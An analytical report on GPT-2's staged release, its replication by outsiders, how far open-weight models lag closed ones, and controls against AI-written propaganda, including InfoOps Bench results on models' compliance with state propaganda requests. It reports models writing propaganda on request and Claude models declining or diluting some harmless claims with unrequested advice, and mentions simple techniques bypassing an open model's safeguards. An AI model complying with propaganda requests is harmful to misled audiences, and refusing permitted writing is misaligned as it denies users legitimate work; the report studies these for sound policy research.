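OpenAI gave four universities and institutes early access to the larger versions of GPT-2. Cornell studied how readers respond to the model's text, the University of Oregon studied bias in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether its text can be detected after fine-tuning. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists could use it. Some partners received the model itself, and others could only generate text from it through a secure interface.

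Solaiman and colleagues published the main terms of the contract. Partners could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research and could not pass it on. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The contract tightly limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's, which was unlimited.

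Such contracts take a lot of negotiation, and each additional partner could leak the model. If each partner independently had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8% with four partners and 45% with thirty. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI was releasing in stages, leaked 12 days after the company first let people use the model on its servers.

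The Grover team, by contrast, shared its largest model with more than 30 research teams. Its lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he vetted applicants by searching for their names online. Many more researchers could study the model, but an impostor would have had little trouble getting it.

### Three tiers of actor

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers into three tiers. People in the lowest tier have little skill or money, and may have a cause or just be curious. People in the middle tier can program and could build a tool for flooding websites with spam. The top tier consists of skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that work for states. Security specialists call these groups advanced persistent threats.

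To watch the two lower tiers, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, a few of them with explicit plans, but no malicious code and no large-scale misuse. Those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. People later discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no working tools that came of it.

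State-backed groups do not plan their work on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that such groups are very hard to monitor and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI left tracking these groups to governments and specialist companies.

The groups that OpenAI was least able to observe were also the most able to train their own model, so monitoring and withholding had the same weakness. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that staged release would mainly affect people with low or moderate skills.

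Later cases suggest that state-backed propagandists are less skilled than the three tiers implied. CopyCop, which has help from Russian military intelligence, repeatedly published articles with its model's notes still in them. Clark writes that the team had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, when few organisations are that capable. Withholding a model may slow a well-funded but clumsy operation more than the tiers imply.

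### What extremists could do with it

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie of the Middlebury centre tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write their propaganda. They fine-tuned separate copies on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts. In their study, which Solaiman and colleagues reprint, each copy picked up the vocabulary and arguments of its source texts, and software could mostly group the outputs by ideology.

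The copies also made mistakes. One passage from the white supremacist copy attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to the copy's usual targets, apparently because a source text had included opposing arguments to rebut them. The study measured the text's ideological consistency and did not test whether it would recruit anyone.

OpenAI concluded that extremists could adapt GPT-2 for misuse but still released the largest version. Withholding it would not have removed this risk, because anyone could already fine-tune the three smaller versions.

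### Grover and Leahy's copy

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover between April and late May 2019. They trained it on news articles, and a user could steer it with a headline and a web address. Zellers wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that training the largest model cost $35,000. The team at first withheld that model from the public, as OpenAI had done with its largest GPT-2 model, but published the code for training it.

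In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, described spending about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on a copy of the largest GPT-2. Google gave him free use of its computing hardware, which he valued at about $43,000. On 6 June, Leahy (2019) published an essay defending his plan to release the model on 1 July and asking readers to persuade him otherwise.

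OpenAI called Leahy almost at once. Clark and two of GPT-2's developers told him more about how propagandists might use the model, which changed some of his views but not his plan. He then heard from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of far more capable AI. According to Shevlane, the researcher told Leahy that releasing this model would probably do little harm, but that it was important for AI developers to be able to delay a release without others undercutting or mocking them, because one day a model might be truly dangerous. Leahy agreed, and on 13 June he announced that he would not publish.

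His copy turned out to be much weaker than he had thought. In *Addendum*, he compared its scores with GPT-2's on three standard collections of text. The scores are perplexities, so lower is better:

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his copy wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but differences in his training method had made the model worse. He thought he could fix them, and that others could save time by starting from his model, so publishing it might still have had some effect. His decision to withhold it shows that an argument about norms could persuade one person who had a copy, but the model he withheld was not powerful.

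### OpenGPT-2 and CTRL

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown with no experience in language modelling, replicated the largest GPT-2 after Leahy had failed to do so. They adapted code that the Grover team had published, so that team's decision to withhold only its largest model gave less protection than it seemed to. The students' model, OpenGPT-2, scored slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 on most tests but better than the 774-million-parameter version.

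Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues gave two reasons in *OpenGPT-2* for publishing their model. They argued that if two beginners could build it, many other people could too, so withholding it protected nobody. They also agreed with Zellers that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. They had tried to contact GPT-2's developers for technical details but got no answer.

The students put the cost at about $50,000, the estimated price of the computing time for one training run. They trained ten models, of which the first was the best, and the whole project used about $500,000 worth of free time on Google's machines. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone could do it for under $10,000 by letting the training run for more than a month. Estimates of what it cost to copy GPT-2 in 2019 differ fiftyfold, depending on whether they include failed attempts and how long the builder will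 wait.

Google had a commercial reason to help the students. It was competing with the chipmaker NVIDIA, and every large model that researchers trained on Google's chips made it easier for the next team to use them. According to Gokaslan, Google's staff were happy to help but wanted the students to release the model quietly. OpenAI's plan could fail even if every rival laboratory cooperated, because a company that sold computing power could benefit from the copies.

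Salesforce, a software company, published CTRL in September. Users could specify the kind of text they wanted, such as a post in the style of a conspiracy-theory forum. This control removed one of GPT-2's main drawbacks for a propagandist. Salesforce discussed the ethics with the Partnership on AI, an industry and non-profit body, but not with OpenAI's policy team. It also asked users not to promote violence or hate, though its researchers admitted that the request had no legal force.

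### How many months the delay bought

OpenAI held back the largest GPT-2 for 264 days, starting on 14 February. Anyone could download a near equivalent from 22 August, 189 days after that date and 75 days before OpenAI released its own model.

Shevlane estimates the delay at about four to seven months. Four months is presumably the delay for an impostor who persuaded the Grover team to share its largest model, and seven months the delay for someone who waited for CTRL.

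These figures apply to people who could only download a finished model. A skilled team with $35,000 could train one in about two months, as the Grover researchers did. Withholding the model would have delayed a state-backed group somewhat and made it spend a sum it could easily afford. It was a much more serious obstacle for a capable student without free computing power.

The delay might have been shorter without other companies' cooperation. Hugging Face, which was developing a chatbot, trained its own version of GPT-2 and promised not to publish a larger model than OpenAI had. AI21, an Israeli company, did the same, although it thought OpenAI had exaggerated the risk. NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters but published only the code. According to the senior member of OpenAI, NVIDIA did this to avoid bad publicity.

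### Was it publicity?

Machine-learning researchers normally share their models, and many resented OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative. Critics said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to attract media attention. Zellers added that journalists had seen a demonstration of the full model while disinformation researchers had only a weaker one to work with.

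The critics were partly right about the motive. Two members of OpenAI told Shevlane that the decision was also symbolic, since they wanted to change how the field published its work before more powerful models arrived, and doing so required attention. But a company can want attention and still believe in the danger, and any developer that calls its own model dangerous will seem to be boasting. The interviews cannot settle whether OpenAI acted for publicity alone, because people rarely admit to that.

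The attention seems to have set off the talk of misuse on the forums, and Leahy told Shevlane that the air of mystery had made GPT-2 more tempting to copy. Clark suspects that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had just published it. This is plausible, but fewer copies would not have meant less access, because everyone would have had the original from the first day.

### Was it futile?

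Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online AI magazine The Gradient, made the most developed case against withholding GPT-2 in his article for the magazine, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that governments have to restrict the first kind, but that the second loses most of its power once people know about it. In his view, because everyone learned to doubt photographs, Photoshop did not ruin society. He added that merely withholding GPT-2 would achieve little, since others would replicate any discovery within years, if not months.

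Zhang was right about replication, but his argument about awareness is weaker for text. In the labelling experiment described earlier, people who knew that an AI had written a message were persuaded almost as much as those who didn't. Knowing that a photograph is fake removes the reason to believe it, whereas an argument can be just as convincing whoever wrote it. Zhang accepted that a short delay with a fixed end date might sometimes be wise, which is close to what OpenAI did.

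In reply, The Gradient's essay *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* objected to the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself. It argued that what people use AI for matters more as AI becomes more powerful.

### Does releasing generators help defence?

Zellers argued in The Gradient that publishing a generator makes people safer. He wrote that current models could not do much damage because they were too hard to control, and that a serious adversary would train a larger one anyway. He added that researchers needed the weights to study possible attacks, and that Grover was the best detector of its own articles.

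Solaiman and colleagues replied that publishing a model also makes misuse easier and that no defence is perfect. Later experience with detection also weakens Zellers' case. Commercial detectors now catch most text from hosted models whose developers have never published the weights, so samples of a model's output seem to be enough to build a detector, and OpenAI had supplied those in May. His argument is stronger for research that changes a model, such as the Middlebury study, but only researchers need the weights for that, not the general public.

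### Did it create a norm?

OpenAI's defenders wanted time to prepare and a precedent for caution, and did not expect to keep GPT-2 secret for good. The nine months produced the partners' studies, a public detector and a model contract. It is less clear whether anyone outside research used the time, and Solaiman and colleagues could only say they hoped the public had adapted.

It was mainly companies that followed the precedent. In early 2020 Google withheld a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters and Microsoft withheld a language model with 17 billion. Shevlane points out that companies have managers who can block a publication, as well as lawyers and press officers who worry about scandal. A university can seldom stop its researchers from publishing. But companies also have commercial reasons to keep their models private, so it is hard to tell how much of their caution was due to OpenAI's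 example.

### Why the absence of misuse proves little

OpenAI would have seen equally little misuse of GPT-2 whether the model was dangerous and withholding it prevented the harm, the model was never much use to propagandists, or a government was using it in secret.

Suppose the chance of seeing no misuse was 90% if the restraint worked and 95% if the danger was small. Someone who first thought these two explanations equally likely would, after nine months of monitoring with no misuse seen, give the first a probability of 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or 49%, which is almost unchanged from 50%.

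The versions OpenAI had already published are more informative. From August, anyone could use the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and readers found its text almost as credible as the largest version's. Restricted access therefore cannot explain why OpenAI saw no misuse of that model. Propagandists either had little use for it, needed more than a few months to adopt it, or used it without being detected.

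OpenAI could have missed cases of misuse. Max Weiss submitted his machine-written comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan only weeks before OpenAI reported its findings, and someone with worse intentions could have done the same without mentioning it on a forum. Weiss used the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had considered safe enough to publish at once, and it could write usable comments as long as a person threw out the bad drafts. This suggests that a model's size was a poor measure of its danger for short texts.

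OpenAI's release of the last version of GPT-2 provided a better test. If withholding it had been preventing a surge in misuse, the surge should have followed the release. Clark wrote in 2024 that everything OpenAI had feared did happen, but mostly with much better models that came out far later. This suggests that GPT-2 itself was less dangerous than the company had thought, although investigators can seldom tell which open-weight model produced a text.

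Clark also concluded that misuse had grown as models became easier to use. Solaiman and colleagues had already warned that a simple public service for producing text in bulk would be a substantial threat, because it would let people without technical skills misuse a model.

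## How soon comparable models reach everyone

OpenAI's restriction on GPT-2 became mostly ineffective after about six months, when two students published a near copy. On most current measures, open-weight models match the best hosted ones after about three to seven months. But much misuse has never required the best model. By early 2024, small open models could write short persuasive texts about as well as the leading hosted models, so withholding a newer model no longer keeps that ability from anyone.

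### How a restricted ability spreads

Other developers can build a similar model, as the students did with GPT-2, and doing so gets cheaper every year. Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison, calculates that OpenAI's original training run used 32 Google chips for a week and cost about $43,000. By January 2026 he could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests in about three hours with eight Nvidia chips, for about $73. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $1 million five years later. This is a rough guide at best, because the figures come from one very small model, and the $73 covers only a single run of a finished training recipe, not the years of work that went into improving it.

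Matching a current leading model is very expensive, but developers with less money can come close. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI estimates that another Chinese company, Moonshot, trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computation used for GPT-5, though it labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

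A rival can also give its weights away. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the key open-weight releases from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to GLM-5.3, by Zhipu AI (known as Z.ai outside China), in August 2026. Chinese companies published nine of the ten models on the list for 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI published the other. An American company that withholds a model cannot control what these rivals publish.

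Weights can also leak. Meta gave LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it, but by March 2023 copies were circulating freely. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite this release as evidence that limits on who may download a model are hard to enforce. A leak ends a restriction more completely than a rival's copy does, because people get the restricted model itself, free and at full quality. They can pass it directly from one computer to another, without relying on a website that could take it down.

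Finally, a developer can train its model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. It sends a hosted model many prompts, records the replies, and fine-tunes its own model to produce similar ones. Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that someone prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to find out what makes it work so well. At $10 per million tokens, 100,000 replies averaging 1,000 tokens each would cost about $1,000. Distillation requires a model's replies but not its weights, so it works on any model that the public can query but not on one that its developer keeps entirely to itself.

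### How Epoch AI measures the lag

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's results on many standard tests into one score. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the last date on which the best closed model scored no higher. The lag for that day is the number of days since then. It grows by one each day until someone publishes a better open model.

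The scores are uncertain because a different selection of tests would have given slightly different ones. To account for this, Epoch AI drew many random samples from its test results and recalculated the scores for each. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous because an open model can pass it while probably being a little worse. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

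Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. This was above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so under the strict rule Kimi was at least five months behind. Its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159, so under the generous rule it may count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or even a later model.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, from October 2025, found that open models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023, with a gap of 7 points. The newer average of four months covers a period of only five months and could depend on when a few models came out, so the increase does not show that open models are falling further behind.

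Both figures probably understate the gap. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Some of that difference may be artificial, because testers often run open models through outside companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse, and because OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the private tests.

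The index also leaves out models that too few people have been able to test. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it to the public in April, and an open model matches it in August. The index would show a lag of four months, although the developer had its model seven months before the open model matched it. Leading developers sometimes hold back their strongest models for commercial or safety reasons.

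### The lag differs between abilities

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another general index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a level that a Claude model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

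Other measurements cover particular abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* presents the institute's hacking tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index to measure the same ability.

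| Measurement | Ability | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking, separate skills | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking, long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
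| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so its figures suggest open models are catching up. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models had earlier taken more than a year to match GPT-4 on one private coding test. The lag varies so much between releases that a trend is hard to see. In Raschka's comparison, leading open models were between 64 and 175 days behind when their weights came out.

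Models with the same general score can also differ widely in a particular ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 and an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, tied at 60 points on Artificial Analysis' general index. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 32.2%, according to Z.ai. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the lag for persuasive writing, and the figures for general ability or hacking cannot simply be assumed to apply to it.

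Even when a model's weights are public, it may be far too large to run on an ordinary laptop. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so most people would have to rent servers or use a company that runs the model for them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year or less. A propagandist who wants to avoid outside companies may therefore have to wait longer than the table suggests, or settle for a weaker model.

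### The time a restriction buys

The benefit of a restriction can be written as a difference between two dates:

time bought = date a comparable model becomes available elsewhere − date of the first model

If the result is zero or negative, people already had a comparable model when the restriction began.

Hacking provides the clearest recent example. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from general sale and gave it to organisations that defend software. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, and let only selected security partners use it during that time. Counting to the end of August, Anthropic's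 restriction gained a little under five months before a comparable model was openly available, including the two weeks from Z.ai's own delay.

This assumes that the two models are comparable. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, argue that they are, because both can build complete attacks on their own. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months does not settle whether the models are comparable. If the lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matches the best closed models of about February, before Mythos Preview. If it is counted back from October, when Barry published the figure, GLM-5.3 matches models from around the time of Mythos Preview. The time gained could therefore be longer than five months.

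The formula also leaves out any effect the restriction may have on the second date. Keeping a model entirely private prevents distillation and could delay rivals. Publicity about a dangerous new ability could speed them up, as Leahy thought had happened with GPT-2.

### The level a misuse needs

For a particular misuse, the important date is when open models become good enough for it, which may come long before they match the best closed model. Suppose a task requires a score of 60 on some scale, the best open model scores 70 and a new closed model scores 90. Restricting the new model does nothing to prevent the task, even though it is 20 points ahead. If the task requires 80, the restriction works until an open model reaches 80. In general, withholding a model prevents a misuse only while

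best open model < level the misuse needs ≤ withheld model

According to Mozilla's figures, open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person under eight hours, but only closed models can handle those of 8 to 12 hours. Someone refused a closed model can therefore still use an open one for a five-hour task. The newsletter Interconnects makes a similar point about ordinary customers, whose costs fall sharply once an open model can do a given task.

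Writing short persuasive text is the best-documented threshold that open models have passed. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the messages of Qwen1.5-7B were not significantly less persuasive than those of GPT-4-Turbo or Claude 3 Opus. According to Epoch AI's data, Alibaba published Qwen1.5-7B on 4 February 2024, 90 days after OpenAI announced GPT-4-Turbo and 29 days before Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. If the models were equally good at this task, withholding GPT-4-Turbo would have delayed public access to this capability by at most 90 days, and withholding Claude 3 Opus would not have delayed it at all. Epoch AI also estimates that Alibaba used less than a hundredth of the computation to train Qwen1.5-7B that OpenAI had used for the original GPT-4.

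The experiment could have missed a difference of a few points, but open models have improved a lot since then. On Epoch AI's index, the original GPT-4 scored 126.0, more than 25 points below the open model Kimi K2.6. Few, if any, short letters or social media posts seem to require a better model than today's open ones.

### Conversations and campaigns that run themselves

No experiment has shown a point beyond which more capable models stop being more persuasive in long conversations. In Hackenburg and colleagues' tests, models trained with more computation persuaded people better. If each improvement makes a model slightly more persuasive, restricting access to a closed model could withhold a small advantage for as long as that model stays ahead of open ones.

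But a propagandist may not need that advantage. The alternative to a chatbot is often a paid person, and ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points in a separate series of experiments. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B moved it by about 6 points without special training. The figures are only roughly comparable because the participants and issues differed, but they suggest that small open models may already be a usable substitute for cheap labour. Further training made Llama more persuasive, but it relied on data that is hard to collect, so restricting access to such data might delay a propagandist more than restricting a model would.

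Besides writing well, a model running a campaign autonomously would have to plan it, operate accounts, watch how people react and change course, perhaps for weeks, without losing track of its aim. Olejnik found that small open models can keep up an invented persona in a short exchange, but that is a much easier task. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. Open models' lag was also longer on these attacks than on separate hacking skills. This could mean that open models are further behind on long tasks with many steps in general, although AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities.

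The threshold for such a campaign also depends on how much a person helps. An operator who checks the work every morning can use a much weaker model than one who leaves the model alone for a month. State propaganda offices have staff, so they could probably run a largely automated campaign sooner than a lone amateur.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues wanted analysts to compare the risk of open models with what people could already do. They proposed six steps, adapted from how security engineers study threats. The last column applies each step to a propaganda office that wants short posts and articles.

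| Step | Question | Short propaganda texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources? | A state-backed office with staff and servers fills fake accounts and news sites |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | A great deal: the Internet Research Agency did it with 400 employees |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Platforms remove accounts, and investigators trace shared servers |
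| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | Cheaper, more varied text that no provider sees |
| 5. New defences | How easily can people adapt? | Detectors and account signals still work, but the office can leave out a watermark |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | That undiscovered campaigns resemble the known ones |

The answer to the fourth step depends on what the model is compared with. Musser estimates that a reliable model can cut the cost of writing by up to 70% compared with hiring writers. An open model mainly lets the office escape the monitoring that comes with a hosted one. Losing that monitoring matters, because ChatGPT's records led investigators to the campaign against Takaichi. Kapoor and colleagues rightly add that analysts should not assume a hosted model's safeguards work, and that campaign went ahead after the model refused to help. For short texts,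 another open model adds almost nothing to those anyone can already download.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete, including Musser's on disinformation. They meant that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong. The framework works best as a checklist for finding such gaps. Kapoor and colleagues say it cannot be used to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks. It also misses dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

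### Small increments and a moving baseline

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increments add up. Suppose each of ten releases makes campaigns 5% more effective, which is too little for anyone to notice. Together they make campaigns 63% more effective, because 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63. Analysts could avoid missing this cumulative effect by comparing each release with both the models already available and a fixed starting point, such as the year before the first release.

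Each release also changes the baseline for judging the next. If two companies have equally capable models, the first to publish adds all the risk, and the second can truthfully say it adds almost none. Each may then publish early on the grounds that the other soon will. But even if a rival will probably publish in four months, restricting a model now could delay public access until then. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can help identify a need for coordination but cannot bring it about.

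The conclusions also go out of date. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, and knew of no evidence that criminals had used them successfully for this. By September 2026 Fasano and colleagues had an open model that could build complete attacks by itself, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of tests. The 2024 judgement may have been correct for the models available then, but it is not a sound reason to release a model now.

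### What a few months are worth

Even a short delay can help if defenders use it. AISI describes the lag as time for people who protect computer systems to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the fix. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them.

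Nobody can fix people's susceptibility to persuasive text in advance, the way developers can patch software. Defenders could still use a delay before comparable models reach everyone to train detectors on a new model's output or to get agencies to verify who sent a letter. But they could do most of that without a delay, and for short texts the delay is already over.

For persuasive conversations, a delay might matter more near an election, because the effects fade and a campaign would want to reach voters shortly before they vote. A four-month restriction would cover an American election in November if it began in August, but would expire long before the election if it began the previous December.

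## Controls on hosted models and on models anyone can download

For short texts, withholding a new model no longer keeps much from anyone, so most of what developers can still do concerns models that people already use. The provider of a hosted model can refuse requests, monitor accounts, ban users and share leads with other companies. The developer of an open-weight model has to act before publication, by attaching a licence, training the model to refuse, leaving material out of the training data or testing what the model can do. Platforms, web hosts and agencies can act later, whichever model wrote the text. Each control depends on a condition that may not hold:

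| Control | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A request that looks harmful by itself | The request looks ordinary, or another model accepts it |
| Monitoring accounts | Records of many requests by one user | The user works with several providers or on a local machine |
| Bans | A way to recognise a user who returns | The user opens a new account unnoticed |
| Sharing leads | Another company that sees part of the same campaign | The rest of the campaign is out of every company's sight |
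| Licence | A known user whom a court can reach | The user is anonymous or works for a foreign state |
| Refusal training in open weights | Users who leave the weights as they are | Someone retrains the model |
| Removing training data | A harmful skill separate from useful ones | The skill is part of ordinary writing |
| Tests before release | A realistic test, and a developer willing to hold the model back | The test measures the wrong thing |
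| Removing accounts and sites | Signs that they belong together | The operator replaces them quickly |
| Confirming senders | A way to reach the person named | The campaign controls the address |

### How often models refuse

In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse to promote claims from real state propaganda. Their software collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, and picks out claims that would do harm if many people believed them. Each week it samples 50 new claims and asks 17 models from 8 providers to write a social media post promoting each one. It frames the request in four ways, from a bare instruction to one that gives the model a role such as news influencer or campaigner. None mentions where the claim came from or whether it is true.

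A Mistral model then judges the answers. An answer counts as compliance if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse, but not if it refuses or takes most of the harm out of the claim. The judge's ratings matched those of human raters 92.3% of the time. Mistral's own models got the worst results, so the judge does not seem to have been biased towards them.

The researchers also tried 50 harmless political statements, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics. These are the results for ten of the models in July 2026:

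| Model | Complied with propaganda claims | Complied with harmless claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13.2% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63.8% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.5% | 91% |
| GLM 5.2 | 75.6% | 99% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.3% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | 90.7% | 96% |

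One week of testing gives about 200 answers per model, so chance can move a result near 50% by seven points or more, and small differences between models mean little. The large differences have more to do with which company made the model than with its size. Mistral's three models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, complied 88 to 91% of the time and invented extra details in more than 60% of their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time but toned down the claim in about a third of its posts.

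The bare request succeeded more often than any of the elaborate framings. Most of the failures to refuse therefore happened because the models treated the request as ordinary copywriting, not because a cover story misled them.

The three Claude models wrote the least propaganda, but they also fell short on about 30% of the harmless claims. Some of these failures were not refusals. Haiku often wrote the post but added unrequested advice about journalism, which the judge counted as weakening the claim. Across the 19 models in this part of the study, including two older ones, the correlation between compliance on propaganda and compliance on harmless claims is about 0.80. Without the Claude models it falls to about 0.44, so much of the apparent trade-off comes from one company's products. GPT-5.4 Mini complied with 34% of the propaganda claims and 96% of the harmless ones, which shows that a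 model can refuse most propaganda and still produce ordinary political writing. No model in the test got propaganda compliance down to 10% without a large drop in compliance on harmless claims.

A low compliance rate can also reflect censorship. When Quelle and colleagues tried 50 well-founded statements critical of China, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 18% of the requests, compared with 96% for harmless claims. Kimi K3's rate fell from 88% to 24%, partly because Moonshot's servers blocked 55 of the 200 requests before the model could answer. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets the model without that filter.

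The benchmark covers only English, and it measures whether models are willing to write propaganda, not whether anyone would believe it. At the measured rates, 1,000 requests for propaganda would yield about 90 usable posts from Claude Haiku and about 907 from Ministral 14B, an open-weight model. A propagandist can choose between them, so the most willing model that is good enough matters more than the strictest one, which limits what a single developer can achieve by making its own model refuse.

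### Requests that look like everyone else's

Refusals also require the model, or a filter in front of it, to recognise a bad request. For persuasive text this is often impossible, because a propaganda office and a pensioner may use the same words to ask for a letter against shorter library hours. If one such request in 1,000 came from a campaign, a provider that blocked them all would refuse 999 ordinary requests for every one from the campaign. A better filter would not help, because the request does not contain the information needed to tell them apart. The claims in InfoOps Bench are easier to recognise because they would be harmful if people believed them, but many campaign texts contain no such claim. Most articles on the CopyCop sites, for example, are rewritten news.

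A provider can identify campaigns better by looking at everything an account has done. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to a campaign, and half of the campaign accounts ask for letters in more than 50 different names in a day. If only one ordinary account in 100,000 does the same, about a third of the accounts that do this belong to campaigns. That justifies a review by staff but not an automatic ban, because the other accounts may belong to teachers preparing an exercise or companies writing to their customers.

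OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Some of their requests were routine office tasks that no filter should block, such as extracting usernames from text, removing links and arranging data for a spreadsheet. But the accounts also asked for code to automate logins on several social networks and had ChatGPT polish work reports that mentioned their security precautions. Together, the requests made the purpose fairly clear.

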